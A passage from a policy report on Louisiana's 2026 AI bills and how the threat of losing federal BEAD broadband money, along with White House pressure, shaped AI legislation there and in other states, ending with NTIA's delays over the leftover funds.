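LAMMICO, a malpractice insurer, linked the choice of disclosure over consent to the benefits and risks of the software, which can save doctors time typing. This is the insurer's interpretation, not the legislature's, but it is plausible because a consent rule would have made clinics keep a second way of taking notes. The difference may be smaller in practice than it looks, since a patient who is told about the recording can still object. The law firm AGG, in *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient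 Encounters*, advises clinics to decide in advance how they will respond to objections.

### No general rule for chatbots

Louisiana did not pass a law requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human, though Ungovr reports that two such bills, SB 243 and SB 264, passed both chambers. The Legislature's official list of Senate bills describes SB 243 as a bill on stopping and boarding boats and SB 264 as one on nurses who administer anesthetics. LegiPlex's *Louisiana Senate Bill SB243* (2026) also describes SB 243 as a boating bill.

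The error matters because a chatbot disclosure law would have been the session's most significant AI measure for consumer businesses. The actual bills with such a rule did badly. In March, the House withdrew HB 734, which would have required every bot operator to tell users that they were not talking to a person.

A narrower bill from a Republican senator, Bob Hensgens, also failed. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2026) would have regulated mental health chatbots. It proposed disclosures to users, safety protocols, and rules on advertising and the use of personal information, and it would have let the attorney general seek civil penalties. The bill was to take effect as soon as the governor signed it. LegiList still showed it in committee in early May, and it is missing from the House's list of completed AI measures.

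### HB 190 and the duty of reasonable care

Of these bills, HB 190, by Representative Laurie Schlegel, a Republican, came closest to a broad rule for software companies. The Louisiana State Law Institute, which drafts proposed changes to state law, had written its central sentence, which would impose a duty of reasonable care on anyone who designs, develops, licenses, manufactures or sells software with "an interactive or personalized user experience" based on user data. The text never mentioned AI, but it would have covered chatbots, recommendation systems and much ordinary software.

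HB 190 would have established that companies owed users a duty of care, which companies could otherwise dispute in every case. Duty is only the first element of a negligence claim, so a person who sued under the bill would still have had to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused a real injury. The bill would not have affected other claims, such as those under the state's product liability law (Louisiana Legislature's *HB No. 190* (2026)).

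The House passed the bill 98–0 on March 17, the date given in LegiPlex's *Louisiana House Bill HB190* (2026). Lunsford (2026) complained in *Ambiguous bill regulating software developers would lead to more lawsuit abuse* that this took under 30 seconds, with almost no debate. The column also wrongly described the bill as already enacted.

Opponents were better organized when the bill reached the Senate's Judiciary A Committee on April 28. Citizen Portal's *Law Institute bill on a duty of care for digital products* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that a Pelican Institute witness called the draft "incredibly broad" and warned that it could endanger federal funding. (The summary names her as Erin Bridal, evidently a mistake for Erin Bendily.) Professor Tom Galligan of the Law Institute replied that the text was deliberately narrow and that courts would work out the rest, as they do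 in other negligence cases. Schlegel agreed to set the bill aside while the drafters refined it.

There is little evidence that the broadband threat stopped this bill too. The witness raised several other objections at the same hearing, including the effect on investment and the danger of a patchwork of state rules. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, sent the committee a long letter that day and did not mention federal money. It objected that the bill did not define "reasonable care", so companies would learn what the law required only by being sued, and that even weak lawsuits could ruin a start-up.

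NetChoice's point about cost is fair, particularly for small developers who cannot afford to defend a case they would win. Its complaint about vagueness is less convincing because it would also apply to negligence law, which holds drivers and shopkeepers to a standard of reasonable care without a statutory list of what that means. Software is newer, so developers have fewer past cases to guide them, but courts can build up that case law only if people are able to sue.

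Schlegel brought the bill back a week later. On May 5 the committee adopted, without objection, amendments that limited the duty to preventing "reasonably foreseeable injury to a minor" and required expert testimony to prove a violation (Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Committee Amendments* (2026)). These changes addressed the complaints about breadth and weak lawsuits. They also turned a general liability bill into a child safety bill, which may have been meant to reassure anyone worried about Washington, but there is no direct evidence of that intent.

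The amended bill lost 25 minutes later. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Committee on Judiciary A* (2026) records one vote for sending it to the full Senate, four against and one abstention. Beth Mizell, a Republican, voted yes. Alan Seabaugh, also a Republican, and three Democrats, Jay Luneau, Gary Carter and Sam Jenkins, voted no. The chair, Gregory Miller, abstained.

Luneau, who had given up his own insurance bill in March to protect the broadband money, made the formal objection to HB 190 and may have had the same worry again. But the amendments may have put off the Democrats by making the bill less useful to injured people, since adults lost its protection and experts are expensive. Seabaugh disliked new liability of any kind. The record doesn't include reasons for anyone's vote. HB 190 died after Schlegel tried to save it and lost a vote, whereas the sponsors of the March bills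 had quietly given up.

### The clause missing from the privacy law

Senator Patrick Connick's SB 386, now Act 502, gives Louisiana a general data privacy law. It applies to companies that do business in the state and either have annual revenue above $25 million, handle the personal information of at least 75,000 consumers, households or devices a year, or earn at least half their revenue from selling personal data. The attorney general enforces the act, and consumers cannot sue under it. Until July 31, 2027, companies get 30 days to correct a violation.

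The version that the Senate passed in April mentioned an "artificial intelligence system" once, in a rule for processors (companies that handle data for other companies). The rule would have required them to help their clients secure personal data that an AI system collected, stored or processed. In *Louisiana Becomes the Twenty-Second Privacy State*, Lee, Loring and colleagues (2026) traced the wording to a Texas law. The House Commerce Committee rewrote the rule and dropped the reference. The House then passed the bill 94–0 on May 18, and the Senate accepted the changes 34–0 two days later.

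Lee and colleagues consider the deletion a deliberate choice not to name AI as something the state regulates. They note that the same amendments added protections for business, including a First Amendment clause and exceptions for companies complying with federal law. They do not connect the deletion to the broadband threat, and apparently no legislator has either. The committee acted after two months of warnings about AI laws, so a connection is possible, but the timing alone is not evidence of one.

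The content of the act counts against the suspicion that the committee removed the AI clause to protect the broadband money. Removing it changed very little, because processors must still help to secure personal data, whether or not AI handles it. A committee trying to protect the money would have done better to delete the rules on profiling, which the administration had more reason to dislike, but those stayed in the act. They let consumers opt out of profiling, meaning fully automated analysis of their personal data, when it leads to important decisions about matters such as insurance, employment, lending or health care. Companies must also assess in advance whether their profiling creates a foreseeable risk of "unlawful disparate impact". In its December order, the administration attacked Colorado's law for its approach to unequal outcomes.

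Lee and colleagues also suggest that the governor might have hesitated to sign a mandate that named AI. But he signed HB 639, which names AI repeatedly, on the same day as SB 386.

The privacy law regulates some of the same decisions as the stalled bills on insurance and employment. It is much weaker than those bills because it covers only large or data-heavy companies, and its definition of profiling excludes decisions in which a person is meaningfully involved. The opt-out does not usually apply when an insurer's employee reviews the software's recommendation. Even so, it affects business use of AI more than any other 2026 law, and it passed both chambers with no votes against it.

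### Why disclosure rules passed

The December order targets unconstitutional disclosure mandates. Louisiana still passed three disclosure mandates because a brief, factual notice, such as a doctor's statement that software is recording the visit, is usually constitutional.

This explanation works well for HB 475 but less well for the campaign laws. Political speech has the strongest First Amendment protection, so a rule that makes campaigns label their own advertisements is easier to challenge than one that requires a notice in a clinic. The notice to patients in Luneau's SB 246 was as factual as the one in HB 475. Under the order's own test, the disclosure rule that legislators enacted in June was riskier than the fairly safe one they abandoned in March.

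Bayham's bills help explain why. His HB 686 would have made it a crime to place a call using AI without the required disclosure, punishable by a fine of up to $750 and up to six months in jail, according to LegiPlex's *Louisiana House Bill HB686* (2026). His HB 639 required much the same disclosure, but only from political campaigns that use a public figure's voice. Both bills dealt with the same technology, but only HB 639, which left ordinary businesses alone, became law. HB 686's criminal penalties could also have lost it some votes if it had reached the floor. Bayham's third bill, HB 230 on labeling AI-generated content, would also have applied to ordinary businesses, and it stalled too.

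In health care, too, a narrow bill got further than a broad one. HB 197 would have listed permitted and prohibited uses of AI by health care providers, with penalties for unauthorized use. The state's association of family physicians opposed it, partly because it did not define AI well enough, according to the association's bill list (LAFP, 2026). The bill was still in committee when the session ended. HB 475, which required only a one-sentence statement from providers before an appointment, passed on the floor without opposition.

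Few organized interests had a reason to fight the disclosure bills that passed. Technology companies and broadcasters won exemptions from the two campaign laws, and the Pelican Institute had already named election interference and fraudulent robocalls among the harms it thought worth targeting. Legislators had their own reason to support the campaign bills, since elected officials are among the people most likely to appear in a fake campaign video. Federal officials reportedly opposed Representative Vincent Cox's two bills, but the published accounts of the White House's contacts with Louisiana mention no objection to the campaign bills.

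Under the December order, the Commerce Department must look for unconstitutional disclosure rules, no matter who has to make the disclosure. The order's supporters could fairly argue that states should still be free to require labels on campaign advertisements, because the administration wanted to stop states from burdening the AI industry and these labels hardly burden it. Louisiana's legislators seem to have been guided less by the order's text than by a sense of which businesses would complain.

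### The final count

Louisiana's 20 bills with AI as their stated subject, together with HB 190, HB 475 and SB 386, ended as follows:

| Outcome | Bills | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | HB 119, HB 459, HB 475, HB 639, SB 42, SB 110, SB 386 | 7 |
| Formally withdrawn | HB 734, SB 246 | 2 |
| Defeated in a committee vote | HB 190 | 1 |
| Deferred in committee at the sponsor's request | HB 880 | 1 |
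| Left on the Senate calendar | SB 474 | 1 |
| Left in committee | HB 157, HB 197, HB 230, HB 295, HB 421, HB 425, HB 686, HB 791, SB 5, SB 346, SB 347 | 11 |

The count of enacted bills includes SB 42, although its act number is missing. More sponsors gave up than the two formal withdrawals suggest, because Cox had dropped HB 157 and HB 421 in March by leaving them in committee instead of formally withdrawing them. None of the bills that can be matched to the seven dropped in March was revived.

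Seven of the 23 AI bills passed, or 30 percent. Members filed 1,784 bills in total in 2026, according to the House's summary. Louisiana numbers its acts in order and there is an Act 806, so at least 806 bills, or 45 percent, became law. At that rate, about ten of the 23 AI bills would have passed.

The gap of three bills is a poor measure of the funding threat's effect. Many of the 1,784 bills named a stretch of highway or created a license plate, and such bills pass far more easily than new rules for insurers. Some of the 16 failed bills would have failed in any year. For three of them, SB 246, HB 157 and HB 421, the sponsor has said publicly that the broadband money was the reason the bill failed.

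## What other states did under the same threat in 2026

Every state with BEAD money left over faced the same threat as Louisiana in 2026, but their legislatures reacted differently. Lawmakers in Missouri and Virginia held back AI bills to protect the money, as some Louisiana sponsors did. Illinois and New York passed new AI laws anyway. In Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska, White House officials objected to particular bills, but broadband does not come up in the published accounts of those talks.

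### California's internet price bill in 2025

NTIA had already used BEAD money against a state bill before Trump signed the December order. Assemblymember Tasha Boerner, a Democrat, wanted internet providers in California to offer households in certain public assistance programs a plan for no more than $15 a month. The Assembly passed her bill, AB 353, by 52 to 17 on June 4, 2025, according to the California Assembly Democratic Caucus' *California Assembly Passes $15-a-Month Internet Bill* (2025). Two days later, NTIA rewrote BEAD's rules.

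Boerner gave up the bill in July after talking to NTIA. She said she had to choose between the bill and the state's BEAD grant (Broadband Breakfast, *California's Affordable Broadband Bill Dead for 2025*, 2025). According to Broadband Communities, NTIA had told her that "explicit or implicit rate regulation would disqualify a state for access". California therefore risked losing its whole $1.86 billion, including the construction money. In a statement quoted by Telecompetitor, Boerner said she still disagreed that the federal government could preempt California on this subject.

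Community Networks' *Whodunit Brewing in California* raises the possibility that NTIA was acting for the industry. Large internet providers had fought a New York law similar to California's AB 353 in court. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, they asked the Trump administration to stop other states from copying the law. California's Senate had not yet voted on AB 353, so the providers might also have defeated it there without federal help. The legislature later reused the bill's number for a measure about an inspector general at the Public Utilities Commission (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 353*, 2025).

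New York kept its own price law, which caps a basic plan at $20 a month for qualifying households. *The $21 Billion Question* (Santorelli and Karras, October 2025) called the status of the state's $664 million BEAD grant unclear because of the law. NTIA has since approved the plans of all 56 states and territories (Fierce Network, *NTIA signs off on Illinois BEAD final proposal*, 2026), so the law did not stop New York from winning approval. The state may have had to make some concession for subsidized providers, but the warning that Boerner received was evidently not final.

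The agency that controlled the money had told Boerner which rule her bill would break. Sponsors of AI bills in March 2026 could not get a similar answer from NTIA because it had not yet written its conditions.

### Where the White House intervened directly

Utah was the first known case. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored HB 286, which would have required developers of frontier AI models (the most advanced ones) to publish safety and child protection plans, assess catastrophic risks, and report safety incidents to the state's AI policy office. On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the state Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), declaring itself "categorically opposed" to the bill and calling it "unfixable". The memo gave no reasons and did not mention broadband money.

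Fiefia told NPR that the administration's intervention kept the bill from getting a vote (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). The memo alone can't explain this, because the bill had been stuck in the House since the beginning of February (KUER, *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026). But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on February 15 that White House officials had also been urging Fiefia directly for about two weeks to drop the bill, so the pressure began at roughly the time it stopped moving. The officials reportedly offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable.

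Utah also had less money at stake than Louisiana. Its entire BEAD grant was $317 million, according to ACLP's *Utah*. That is well under half of what Louisiana had left over after construction.

Tennessee provides the clearest evidence of federal influence because the bill's sponsor described it publicly. On March 24, Senator Ken Yager, a Republican, told a committee that his bill, SB 2171, would protect children by regulating frontier models and companion chatbots. Two weeks later he supported an amendment that removed the frontier rules, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. "This bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House," Yager told a second committee on April 7, adding that the change followed a phone call that morning. His remarks appear in another Axios report titled *Scoop* (2026), published two days after the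 hearing.

The amended bill still applied only to large companies. StateScoop reported that it defined frontier developers partly by annual revenue above $500 million, but Yager said it would no longer regulate a company simply for being a frontier developer. Louisiana's SB 474 used the same revenue threshold and kept its rules on catastrophic risk. A Louisiana Senate committee approved SB 474 eight days after Yager's hearing, so by then the White House either had not objected to it or had not persuaded the committee.

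Republican Senator Tanya Storer's LB 1083 in Nebraska took much the same course. It began as a bill on transparency and risk management for AI developers, modeled on laws in California and New York. After White House officials spoke to lawmakers about it, legislators narrowed it to chatbots. A White House official told Axios that the administration was eager to work with partners to carry out its framework. A source familiar with the matter described the talks as part of a broader conversation about the president's priorities.

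### Where lawmakers held back on their own

Missouri is the best evidence that the broadband funding threat could stop a bill without a call from Washington. A bill by Senator Joe Nicola, a Republican, would have made a person or organization, never the AI system itself, liable for any harm AI causes. It would also have barred AI from owning property, running a corporation or marrying anyone. During the Senate debate, another Republican, Jamie Burger, read Trump's entire executive order aloud and asked Nicola to respond. Nicola answered that "an executive order is not law".

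The bill had stalled by early April. Quinn (2026), in *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds*, reports that nearly $900 million was at stake and that Nicola thought the fear of losing it was the main reason for opposition. There is no report that federal officials had contacted anyone about the bill. Nicola said he would ask the White House for its opinion.

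NTIA had already approved an $814 million construction plan for more than 200,000 locations in Missouri, and the December order did not put that money at risk. Missouri's senators made the same mistake about the money as Representative Cox in Louisiana. Senator Jason Bean warned that the bill could endanger plans to bring internet service to areas that had none, and Nicola himself said rural senators needed the funds "to get fiber out to the people".

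In Virginia, Delegate Cliff Hayes turned his bill to create a voluntary system for certifying trustworthy AI providers into a study. Radio IQ's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026) compares the proposed system to the Better Business Bureau. Hayes blamed the executive order and said $1.48 billion was at stake. That was Virginia's whole grant, but only $936 million was at risk, so he overstated the possible loss by more than half. Hayes, a Democrat, chairs the House technology committee in a legislature that his party controls, and he had no reason to do Trump a favor. His case is good evidence that the money mattered, even though his bill was one of the mildest AI bills of the year.

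Virginia's legislature also angered Senator Tara Durant, a Republican, by killing her bill on chatbots and children. It passed a bill on AI in schools by Delegate Sam Rasoul, a Democrat. Rasoul had wanted a mandate but settled for data collection and guidance, and said the aim was "not to encroach on the EO".

Florida had slightly more unspent money than Virginia, but the main obstacle in its legislature was House Speaker Daniel Perez. The state Senate passed an "AI Bill of Rights" backed by Governor Ron DeSantis in the first week of March. Perez refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws, Axios reported. A House bill requiring parental consent for minors to use certain chatbots sat in committee for almost two months, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). Neither report describes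 a call from the White House to Perez or quotes him on broadband. He may simply have agreed with Trump, in which case he would have blocked the bill even without the funding threat.

The evidence from Oklahoma is even weaker. Representative Cody Maynard, a Republican, won House approval for three AI bills, but none passed the Senate. He described them in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026) as denying AI legal rights, keeping humans in charge of state agencies' AI, and protecting minors from harmful chatbots. The headline of HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) connects the failures with the order, but Maynard did not. He said that many bills "got caught up in the Senate this year" and that his did not conflict with the president's wishes.

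Oklahoma's legislators had also been reluctant to regulate AI before the order. A 2025 bill against deepfakes of candidates never got a committee hearing, and Representative Hays's 2026 bill on the same subject died after one committee vote. Hays expected colleagues to become more interested once fake ads attacked them personally, according to the Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma continues to lack substantial guardrails for using generative AI*. Oklahoma did enact one AI law, which requires teachers to review AI-generated material before using it in class.

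### States that passed AI laws anyway

State legislators nationwide introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 despite the threat, and Republicans contributed to the increase, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story. The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. This assurance was informal and broader than anything in the order's funding section, but it may have encouraged legislators to write bills about chatbots and children.

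Several Republican-led states passed AI laws. Idaho's governor signed a chatbot bill around the time Louisiana's sponsors told reporters they had given up on their bills (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Proposed State AI Law Update*, 2026). Iowa and Nebraska also passed chatbot laws. Tennessee enacted a law on AI in health care that lets people sue, days before Yager amended his bill at the White House's suggestion.

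Indiana's law is the most relevant to Louisiana. Bloomberg Government reported that by March 11 Governor Mike Braun, a Republican, had signed a bill that included language against processing health claims solely with automated systems. Senator Luneau's SB 246 had the same central aim but was much more demanding, because it required a physician's signature and created a presumption against insurers. A narrower version might have been safe from the funding threat in Louisiana too.

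Texas had already passed a broad AI law in 2025, and it had the most money to lose. It has $2.05 billion left over, according to NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal Texas Overview* (2025). The Texas Tribune reported that a bipartisan group of Texas legislators defended the law after Trump signed the order. The law's sponsor, Republican Giovanni Capriglione, said in March that he was not particularly worried, because the law was "well within the intent of the White House's framework". But declining to repeal a law is easier than passing a new one, so the Texas case is weak evidence of how legislators there would have treated a new bill.

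Democratic-led states went further. Oregon passed a chatbot law that lets users sue for fixed damages. Connecticut regulated companion chatbots and required employers to disclose some uses of AI. Colorado, the only state criticized by name in the December order, passed a law in May that requires companies to tell people when AI influences decisions about them in areas such as employment and housing. One of the bills Cox dropped in Louisiana also dealt with employment disclosure.

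Illinois passed the kind of law that the White House had opposed in Utah and Tennessee. The law's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that the state is "pretty independent." The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires developers of large advanced models to have protocols against catastrophes such as a biological attack, and to let an independent auditor check their compliance. Republicans joined Democrats in a nearly unanimous vote, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

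NTIA approved Illinois's construction plan in August, the month after Pritzker signed the act. After the approval, about $169 million was still at risk under the order. New York already had a law on frontier models and added restrictions on companion chatbots in October, according to the Associated Press's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). California still had its 2025 law on frontier models when it accepted its BEAD grant in November 2026.

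### The dispute among Republicans

Republicans were divided over whether the White House should direct state legislators. In early March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressuring their colleagues in Utah and elsewhere. They called state laws on AI "fully consistent with conservative principles", Axios reported. One signer, Representative Thad Claggett of Ohio, was still willing to ask the White House for its views on his own bill once he finished it.

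Governor Spencer Cox of Utah took a more limited position than his statement that "regulation should be left to the states" suggests. He said he would intervene if a company sold sexualized chatbots to children, but he distinguished that from developing a model in competition with China. This is a sensible place to divide federal from state responsibility, but it only partly supports Fiefia's bill, HB 286. The bill dealt with harms to children and also with catastrophic risks from frontier models, which are closer to the model development that Cox seemed ready to leave to Washington.

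Fiefia supported a federal standard but disagreed with the administration about whether states should act until Congress passes one. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had made the same point in 2025. "It is our states that are standing in the gap," she said, as quoted by the Nashville Scene. The administration's argument that rules should come from Washington would be more persuasive if Congress were close to agreeing on some, but in June leading members of both parties harshly criticized a bipartisan House draft.

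Burger, the Missouri senator who read out the order, thought state laws could not work anyway. He lives 20 miles from Illinois and argued that people would just cross the state line. That may be true of someone determined to misuse AI, but it is a poor objection to Nicola's bill, because a Missouri court can usually hear a case about harm that a company causes in Missouri, wherever the company is based.

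Some conservatives also doubted the administration's motives. A Utah senator said the White House had raised national security concerns about HB 286 but did not explain them. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, replied that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had pushed to let Nvidia sell more chips to China. Toscano considered that a far greater security risk than Fiefia's bill.

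Republicans agreed more about the broadband money. Senators Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Roger Wicker of Mississippi both wanted states to keep their leftover BEAD funds. Missouri Representative Louis Riggs opposed state AI laws because they could cost the state $900 million, but he was equally opposed to a federal plan to keep the money. "They call it savings," he told a committee. "I call it theft." Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa, however, introduced a bill to return the leftover $21 billion to the Treasury.

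### Party, money and subject compared

The table lists 14 states in order of how much BEAD money they had left over. The amounts for Missouri, Florida, Virginia, Louisiana, Colorado, New York, Oklahoma, Nebraska, Idaho, Connecticut and Oregon come from NTIA's overviews, and the amount for Illinois comes from Fierce Network.

| State | Party control | Main kind of bill | Unspent BEAD money (millions) | Direct federal contact | Outcome in 2026 |
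|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | Republican | Liability for AI harm | $946 | None reported | Stalled |
| Florida | Republican | Chatbots, likenesses | $940 | None reported | Blocked by the House speaker |
| Virginia | Democratic | Certification, chatbots | $936 | None reported | Study; chatbot bill killed |
| Louisiana | Republican | Many kinds | $857 | Reported | Some dropped, seven passed |
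| Colorado | Democratic | Automated decisions, chatbots | $406 | None reported | Passed |
| New York | Democratic | Companion chatbots | $377 | None reported | Passed |
| Oklahoma | Republican | Chatbots, legal personhood | $370 | None reported | Failed in the Senate |
| Nebraska | Republican majority, officially nonpartisan | Frontier models, chatbots | $361 | Reported | Frontier rules removed; chatbot law passed |
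| Illinois | Democratic | Frontier models | $169 | None reported | Passed |
| Idaho | Republican | Chatbots | $157 | None reported | Passed |
| Connecticut | Democratic | Chatbots, employment | $137 | None reported | Passed |
| Oregon | Democratic | Chatbots | $101 | None reported | Passed |
| Utah | Republican | Frontier models | At most $317 | Reported | No vote |
| Tennessee | Republican | Frontier models, chatbots | — | Reported | Frontier rules removed |

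Party loyalty partly explains how states responded. All four states where the White House reportedly contacted legislators about AI bills were Republican-led, probably because its officials had more influence there. But Republican-led Idaho passed a chatbot law, and Democrats in Virginia retreated, including Hayes, who cannot have acted out of loyalty to Trump.

The outcomes match the size of the grants surprisingly well. Legislators blocked or abandoned bills in all four states with more than $850 million left over. Of the eight states known to have between $100 million and $410 million left over, all but Oklahoma passed a law regulating AI companies or other private businesses that use AI. This pattern would fit with legislators weighing a bill's benefits against the money they might lose.

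The pattern rests on very few states, however. Florida's speaker gave a reason unrelated to broadband, and Louisiana passed seven AI laws while dropping other bills. The pattern would also have to hold in other states with large amounts of grant money left over, such as Georgia, which has about $1 billion according to NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal Georgia Overview* (2025). Dollar amounts can also mislead, since large states can absorb larger losses. California has $449 million left over, according to NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal* (2026), or about 0.14 percent of an annual budget that The Daily Signal put at about $327 billion. The share of the grant at risk does not predict the outcomes either, because Nebraska and Connecticut passed laws with 89 and 95 percent of their grants left over, compared with 63 percent in Louisiana.

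The subject of the bill best explains where White House officials intervened. They opposed rules for frontier developers in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska. In Tennessee and Nebraska they accepted, or at least did not stop, bills limited to chatbots. In Louisiana, however, HB 734 and rival chatbot bills failed, and so apparently did HB 1188, another chatbot bill that Representative Carlson introduced in the week he withdrew HB 734. Legislators there abandoned or neglected a subject that other Republican states were treating as fairly safe.

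These explanations also overlap too much to separate. Three of the four states with the most money at stake were Republican-led, and White House officials chose to contest frontier bills in states that their party controlled. Illinois and New York acted months after the Commerce Department had missed its deadline, when the threat looked less credible than it had in March. Most bills fail in any year, so a failed AI bill is not evidence of pressure unless somebody involved says so. Reporters also had more reason to write about bills that failed after a White House memo than about bills that failed quietly, and nobody can count the bills that legislators never filed.

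Yager changed one bill within two weeks, on the same day as a White House call, so the call very probably caused the change. In Missouri, fear of losing broadband money held up a bill with no known White House call. Either kind of pressure could therefore have been enough in Louisiana, where legislators faced both within the same few weeks.

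## What became of the broadband money, March to December 2026

The funding condition that Louisiana's legislators feared in March 2026 had apparently not taken effect by early December. NTIA kept postponing its guidance on the leftover BEAD money, so no state could spend any of it on things like training or telehealth, regardless of its AI laws. But in September the agency opened part of the money to new construction, which changed what Louisiana stood to gain or lose.

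### Missed deadlines from March to August

NTIA was supposed to publish two things by March 11: guidance on how states could use the leftover money, and the policy notice on AI laws. In the weeks before the deadline, it held three listening sessions and counted more than 1,700 attendees, 175 speakers and 188 written comments (NTIA, 2026). Some of the ideas were close to BEAD's purpose, such as a reserve fund for homes that earlier programs had missed. According to NTIA's summary of the sessions, speakers also proposed ideas far from that purpose, including technology-free classrooms and a more modern air traffic control system.

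On March 6 Arielle Roth, NTIA's administrator, postponed the guidance. She said the agency needed more time to review the comments, and that state officials would be in Washington the following week to discuss them. Her statement did not mention AI, but the delay also covered the decision on which states might be ineligible for the money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). When Louisiana's sponsors dropped their bills later that month, they could therefore have known that the federal rules were late, but not how late they would be.

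On April 22, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee that NTIA would finish the guidance "over the next two months", according to Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’*. That meant about June 22, three weeks after Louisiana's session ended. A sponsor who had set a bill aside in March to wait for the guidance would have run out of time even if NTIA had finished by then.

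On June 11, Representative April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and three colleagues wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, objecting to the administration's description of the $21 billion as savings for taxpayers. According to their letter, the 2021 law sends money that one state leaves unused to other states, not to the Treasury (Office of Rep. April McClain Delaney, 2026). Lutnick had already testified in February that the states would get the money, so the lawmakers were mainly asking him to put that in writing. They requested an answer by June 16 and had not received one by the end of the month. A written promise would have only partly reassured Louisiana, because money can stay in the program and still go to another state.

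Roth appeared before a House subcommittee on June 30 and promised the guidance "this summer". Doris Matsui of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked about the AI condition. Roth replied that broadband and AI had a "symbiotic relationship" but that she had made "no final decision" on the policy notice, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Her first point resembles the legal theory that McGrail expected the administration to use, that AI creates the demand for fast networks. Her second is odd, because the December order required NTIA to issue the notice. Roth may have meant only that she had not settled its contents.

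Roth publicly attributed the delays to the volume of comments and the need to spend the money well. The difficulty of writing an AI condition that would survive in court may also have slowed NTIA, but she did not say so.

### The second construction round

NTIA approved the last of the 56 state and territorial plans in August and still expected $21 billion to remain. On September 3 it announced that states could use some of this money for a second round of construction grants. The round is for homes and businesses that still lack adequate service but were not eligible for bidding in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). These include places where a provider defaulted on a promise to build service under another program, and places that a company wrongly reported it already served.

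Three Republican senators had asked for such a round in March. One of them, Deb Fischer of Nebraska, thanked NTIA but said she would keep working to let states spend the money on other things, such as precision agriculture, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026).

The new round soon fell behind as well. NTIA had planned to send each state its list of eligible locations on the day of the announcement. On October 7 it was still waiting for coverage data from the Federal Communications Commission, as Neenan reported in *NTIA Still Finalizing Eligible Locations for New BEAD Round* (2026). The lists went out on November 6, two months late, according to Neenan (2026), in *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*. If the deadlines in the September notice run from that day, the schedule is as follows:

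| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| State reviews its list | 30 days | December 6, 2026 |
| State publishes the revised list | 7 days | December 13, 2026 |
| Providers, local governments and nonprofits challenge locations | 30 days | January 12, 2027 |
| State rules on the challenges | 30 days | February 11, 2027 |
| NTIA approves the list and sets a spending cap | Not specified | — |
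| State takes bids and picks winners | 90 days | May 12, 2027 |
| NTIA reviews the state's plan | 90 days | August 10, 2027 |

The last two dates assume that NTIA approves the lists immediately, which its record in 2026 makes unlikely.

### How much Louisiana could spend on new connections

NTIA will cap each state's spending in the new round. According to Broadband Breakfast, the agency will count each state's new locations and look at how much its approved plan spends on a typical one. Louisiana's average is:

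$498,764,087 ÷ 127,108 locations ≈ $3,924 per location

If NTIA simply multiplies this by the number of new locations, Louisiana would need about 218,000 of them to use up its $857 million. That is far more than the 127,108 in its original plan, which was meant to cover nearly everyone without adequate service. A state can ask to exceed the cap only in extraordinary circumstances.

A more realistic cap is much smaller. Researchers at New York Law School estimated that 1,041,099 eligible locations remain nationwide, according to Broadband Breakfast's *About 1 Million BEAD-Eligible Locations Remain, Researchers Say*. Louisiana received about 3 percent of BEAD's money. If it also has about 3 percent of these locations, or roughly 33,000, its cap would be around $130 million. This is a rough guess, and the true number could be a good deal lower. Even at $130 million, more than $700 million of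 the state's leftover money would still have no approved use.

The same researchers initially estimated that $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion would be available nationally for the new round, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*. That is less than half of the $21 billion, so a lot of money would be left over. Michael Santorelli, who directs the research group, warned that the figures could change significantly, partly because construction is getting more expensive.

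### Rural connections and the AI condition

Representative Cox's worry about rural broadband was more accurate after the September notice than it had been in March, because some of the leftover money can now pay to connect rural households that the original plan missed.

It is unclear whether the administration could use the AI condition to keep a state out of the new round. Broadband Breakfast described no such rule in its account of the September notice, and reported that NTIA's later guidance will have to name the states that cannot use the remaining money because of onerous AI laws. If NTIA did try to exclude Louisiana, the state could argue that the order does not apply because money spent on construction is not "non-deployment" money. NTIA could answer that the order was about all the savings from the 2025 rule changes, and that the new round is funded from those savings. Louisiana's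 argument fits the wording better, because the order makes states with onerous laws ineligible only for non-deployment funds.

If NTIA approves Louisiana's new construction plan before it issues an AI condition, less money will be subject to that condition. This gives the state a reason to move quickly through the steps it controls.

### What Louisiana planned and what it received

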